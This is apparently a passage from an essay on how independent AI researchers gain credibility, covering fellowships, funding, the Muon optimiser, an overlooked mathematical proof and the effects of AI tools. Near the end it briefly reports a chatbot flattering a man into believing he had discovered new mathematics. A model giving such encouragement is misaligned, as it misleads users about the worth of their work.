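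Success on a forum may not count for much elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some established academics see LessWrong's users as overconfident and ignorant. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That is reasonable for someone inside the group, but a newcomer who also skipped the conferences would reach neither the people who attend them nor the group itself.

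Fellowships can introduce independent researchers to established ones. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the publication Transformer describes admission as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Researchers can also get grants to pay for their time. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on "navigating transformative AI". The recipients include individual researchers as well as universities and non-profits.

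Employers now recognise these programmes by name. When someone has held a fellowship with thousands of applicants, an employer knows that somebody has already compared them with the others, and this would be true even if the fellowship taught nothing. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone familiar than to vet an unknown applicant, who was "literally a random person from the internet". A fellowship makes an unknown applicant more familiar. It also makes things harder for equally good applicants who just missed a place, because employers may now expect to see a fellowship on their CVs.

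A fellow's later success may not be due only to the programme's name, though, since mentoring and months of paid time also help. Comparing applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected would help estimate the programme's overall effect. Separating the effect of the name from that of the teaching would be harder, because everyone admitted gets both.

Many of the field's donors have ties to effective altruism, and they also fund the training programmes and many of the organisations that hire from those programmes. Researchers who left a university to choose their own questions may end up choosing questions that these donors like if they rely on only a few funders. One reader of Transformer advised people who want to stay independent to have several sources of income, including paid work unrelated to their research.

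Other readers thought the article was out of date. One said that most organisations that train safety researchers now try to recruit outside the original community, and another said that most MATS fellows publish at major conferences. Neither gave figures, but if they are right, fellowships may lead into the wider field as well as a small circle of safety researchers.

### Muon, a method published as a blog post

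Most of these routes give readers a reason to trust the researcher. A method called Muon spread because people could check the result instead.

Muon is an optimiser, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Adam has been the standard optimiser for about a decade, and many researchers have proposed replacements. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) quotes the researcher Michael Crawshaw calling them a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses".

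Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in 2024 during an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time. The contest grew out of code that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had released.

Most of the parameters in a language model sit in rectangular grids of numbers, called matrices. Adam adjusts each number separately, while Muon considers the whole grid. At each step, recent training examples suggest a change G to the grid. Any such change is a sum of simple patterns, P₁ to Pₖ, each multiplied by a strength s:

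G = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + … + sₖPₖ

A few strengths are usually much larger than the rest. If they are 10, 1 and 0.1, the first pattern makes up nearly all of the change, and the model learns little from the third. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the change becomes approximately

P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

multiplied by a step size. Computing the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. It handles only the model's inner layers and leaves the input and output to Adam.

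*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method cut the contest's record training time by about a quarter (a 1.35x speedup). It also cut the record for a standard image-recognition task from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on a single GPU. In a larger test, a model trained with the method matched the biggest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for $175 of computing.

Anyone who doubted the record could download the code, rent the same GPUs and time a run. The contest also dealt with a common weakness of optimiser papers, which is that researchers tune both their own method and its rival, and have little reason to tune the rival well. Here, other contestants had already been trying to make the existing method as fast as they could. Jordan said "I only trust speedruns" and chose not to write a conventional paper, arguing that good-looking published results show little about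 whether an optimiser works.

Contestants then refined Muon and the rest of the training code, and the record has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes. Muon's speed on a small model did not guarantee that it would work on a large one. Moonshot AI tested this at its own expense, published a report, and then used Muon to train Kimi K2. The developers of GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, also adopted it.

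Researchers still disagree about why Muon works. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) found that giving the patterns random strengths, or reversing their original order so that the weakest became the strongest, worked as well as making them equal. As with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the result has held up better than the explanation. The explanation matters for theory, but a company can use Muon to save a quarter of its training time without knowing why it works.

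Jordan now works at OpenAI, so the blog post evidently wasn't a career setback. But Muon is better evidence that people can succeed without a conference paper than that they can succeed alone. The recommended citation names seven authors, Jordan's position at the time is less clear, and a contest built on Karpathy's code had an audience from the start. Many kinds of research also can't be judged by timing a program. kaiokendev's formula for longer texts spread in a similar way because other hobbyists could try it the same evening, but nobody can test an argument about the long-term risks of AI that quickly.

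### Work that people ignore

Some unknown authors get little attention because their work is poor. Scientific American reports that arXiv sometimes receives papers claiming to have "proved Einstein wrong" or found a theory of everything. Ginsparg told Singh that moderators could often reject such a paper after a glance because the author showed no sign of knowing why the claim was so improbable, not because new ideas were unwelcome. Independent researchers can make a milder version of this mistake by repeating published work that a colleague would have told them about.

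The same quick judgement can miss something important. An example from mathematics is the Gaussian correlation inequality, which Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, proved in 2014 after others had tried for decades. Suppose somebody throws darts that scatter around the centre of a board in a bell curve, and a circle and a rectangle share that centre. The inequality states that

chance of hitting both ≥ chance of hitting the circle × chance of hitting the rectangle

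If a dart has a 50% chance of landing inside one shape and a 40% chance of landing inside the other, it has at least a 20% chance of landing inside both. The same holds in any number of dimensions and for any two shapes that are symmetric about the centre and have no dents.

Royen typed the proof in Microsoft Word, which few mathematicians use for papers, put it on arXiv and published it in an obscure journal. Natalie Wolchover reported in *Quanta Magazine* in 2017 that one expert received three claimed proofs at once, including Royen's, checked a different one, found an error and put the others aside. She also reported that the proof became better known only after two Polish mathematicians wrote a clear account of it at the end of 2015. The expert's decision was sensible, because most claimed proofs of famous conjectures are wrong and checking them takes time. Royen also had advantages that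 many independent researchers lack, including a career as a professor and a specialist acquaintance who recognised at once that the proof was right.

### Two effects of AI tools

AI tools can now do much of what an independent researcher would once have needed colleagues for, such as writing code, running analyses and criticising drafts. Boboris reports a sharp rise in papers submitted per author, which suggests that individuals are producing more, though not that the papers are better. Large laboratories still have an advantage because they can use models they have not released, such as the one that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

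Other researchers have the same tools, and Avasthi notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. If readers have no more time than before, the average paper in that category gets about a sixth of the attention it used to. Someone who wrote four papers a year would now have to write 24 to keep the same share of the category, which is the most arXiv's cap allows.

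AI tools also take away one of the few signals that used to help unknown authors. A clear paper with the right references once showed that its author had put in the effort to learn the field. Suppose 20 of 100 papers by unknown authors are good, and 18 of the good papers and 16 of the 80 weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 53% chance of being good. If AI tools raise the number of well-written weak papers from 16 to 72, that chance falls to 20%, the same as for a paper picked at random. Readers who can no longer go by the writing have to study the argument, and those without time for that will probably rely more on names they recognise.

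Feedback from an AI system can also be worse than no feedback. Ginsparg mentioned a man who spent three weeks convinced that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics after a chatbot kept encouraging him, though a colleague might have corrected him on the first day.

AI tools will probably help independent researchers most by making their work easier to check. An author in Royen's position could now ask an AI tool to translate a proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A sceptical expert would then only need to check that the definitions and the final statement were the right ones, which takes much less time than reading the whole proof. Experimenters can do something similar by publishing code that reproduces their main result on a cheap GPU.
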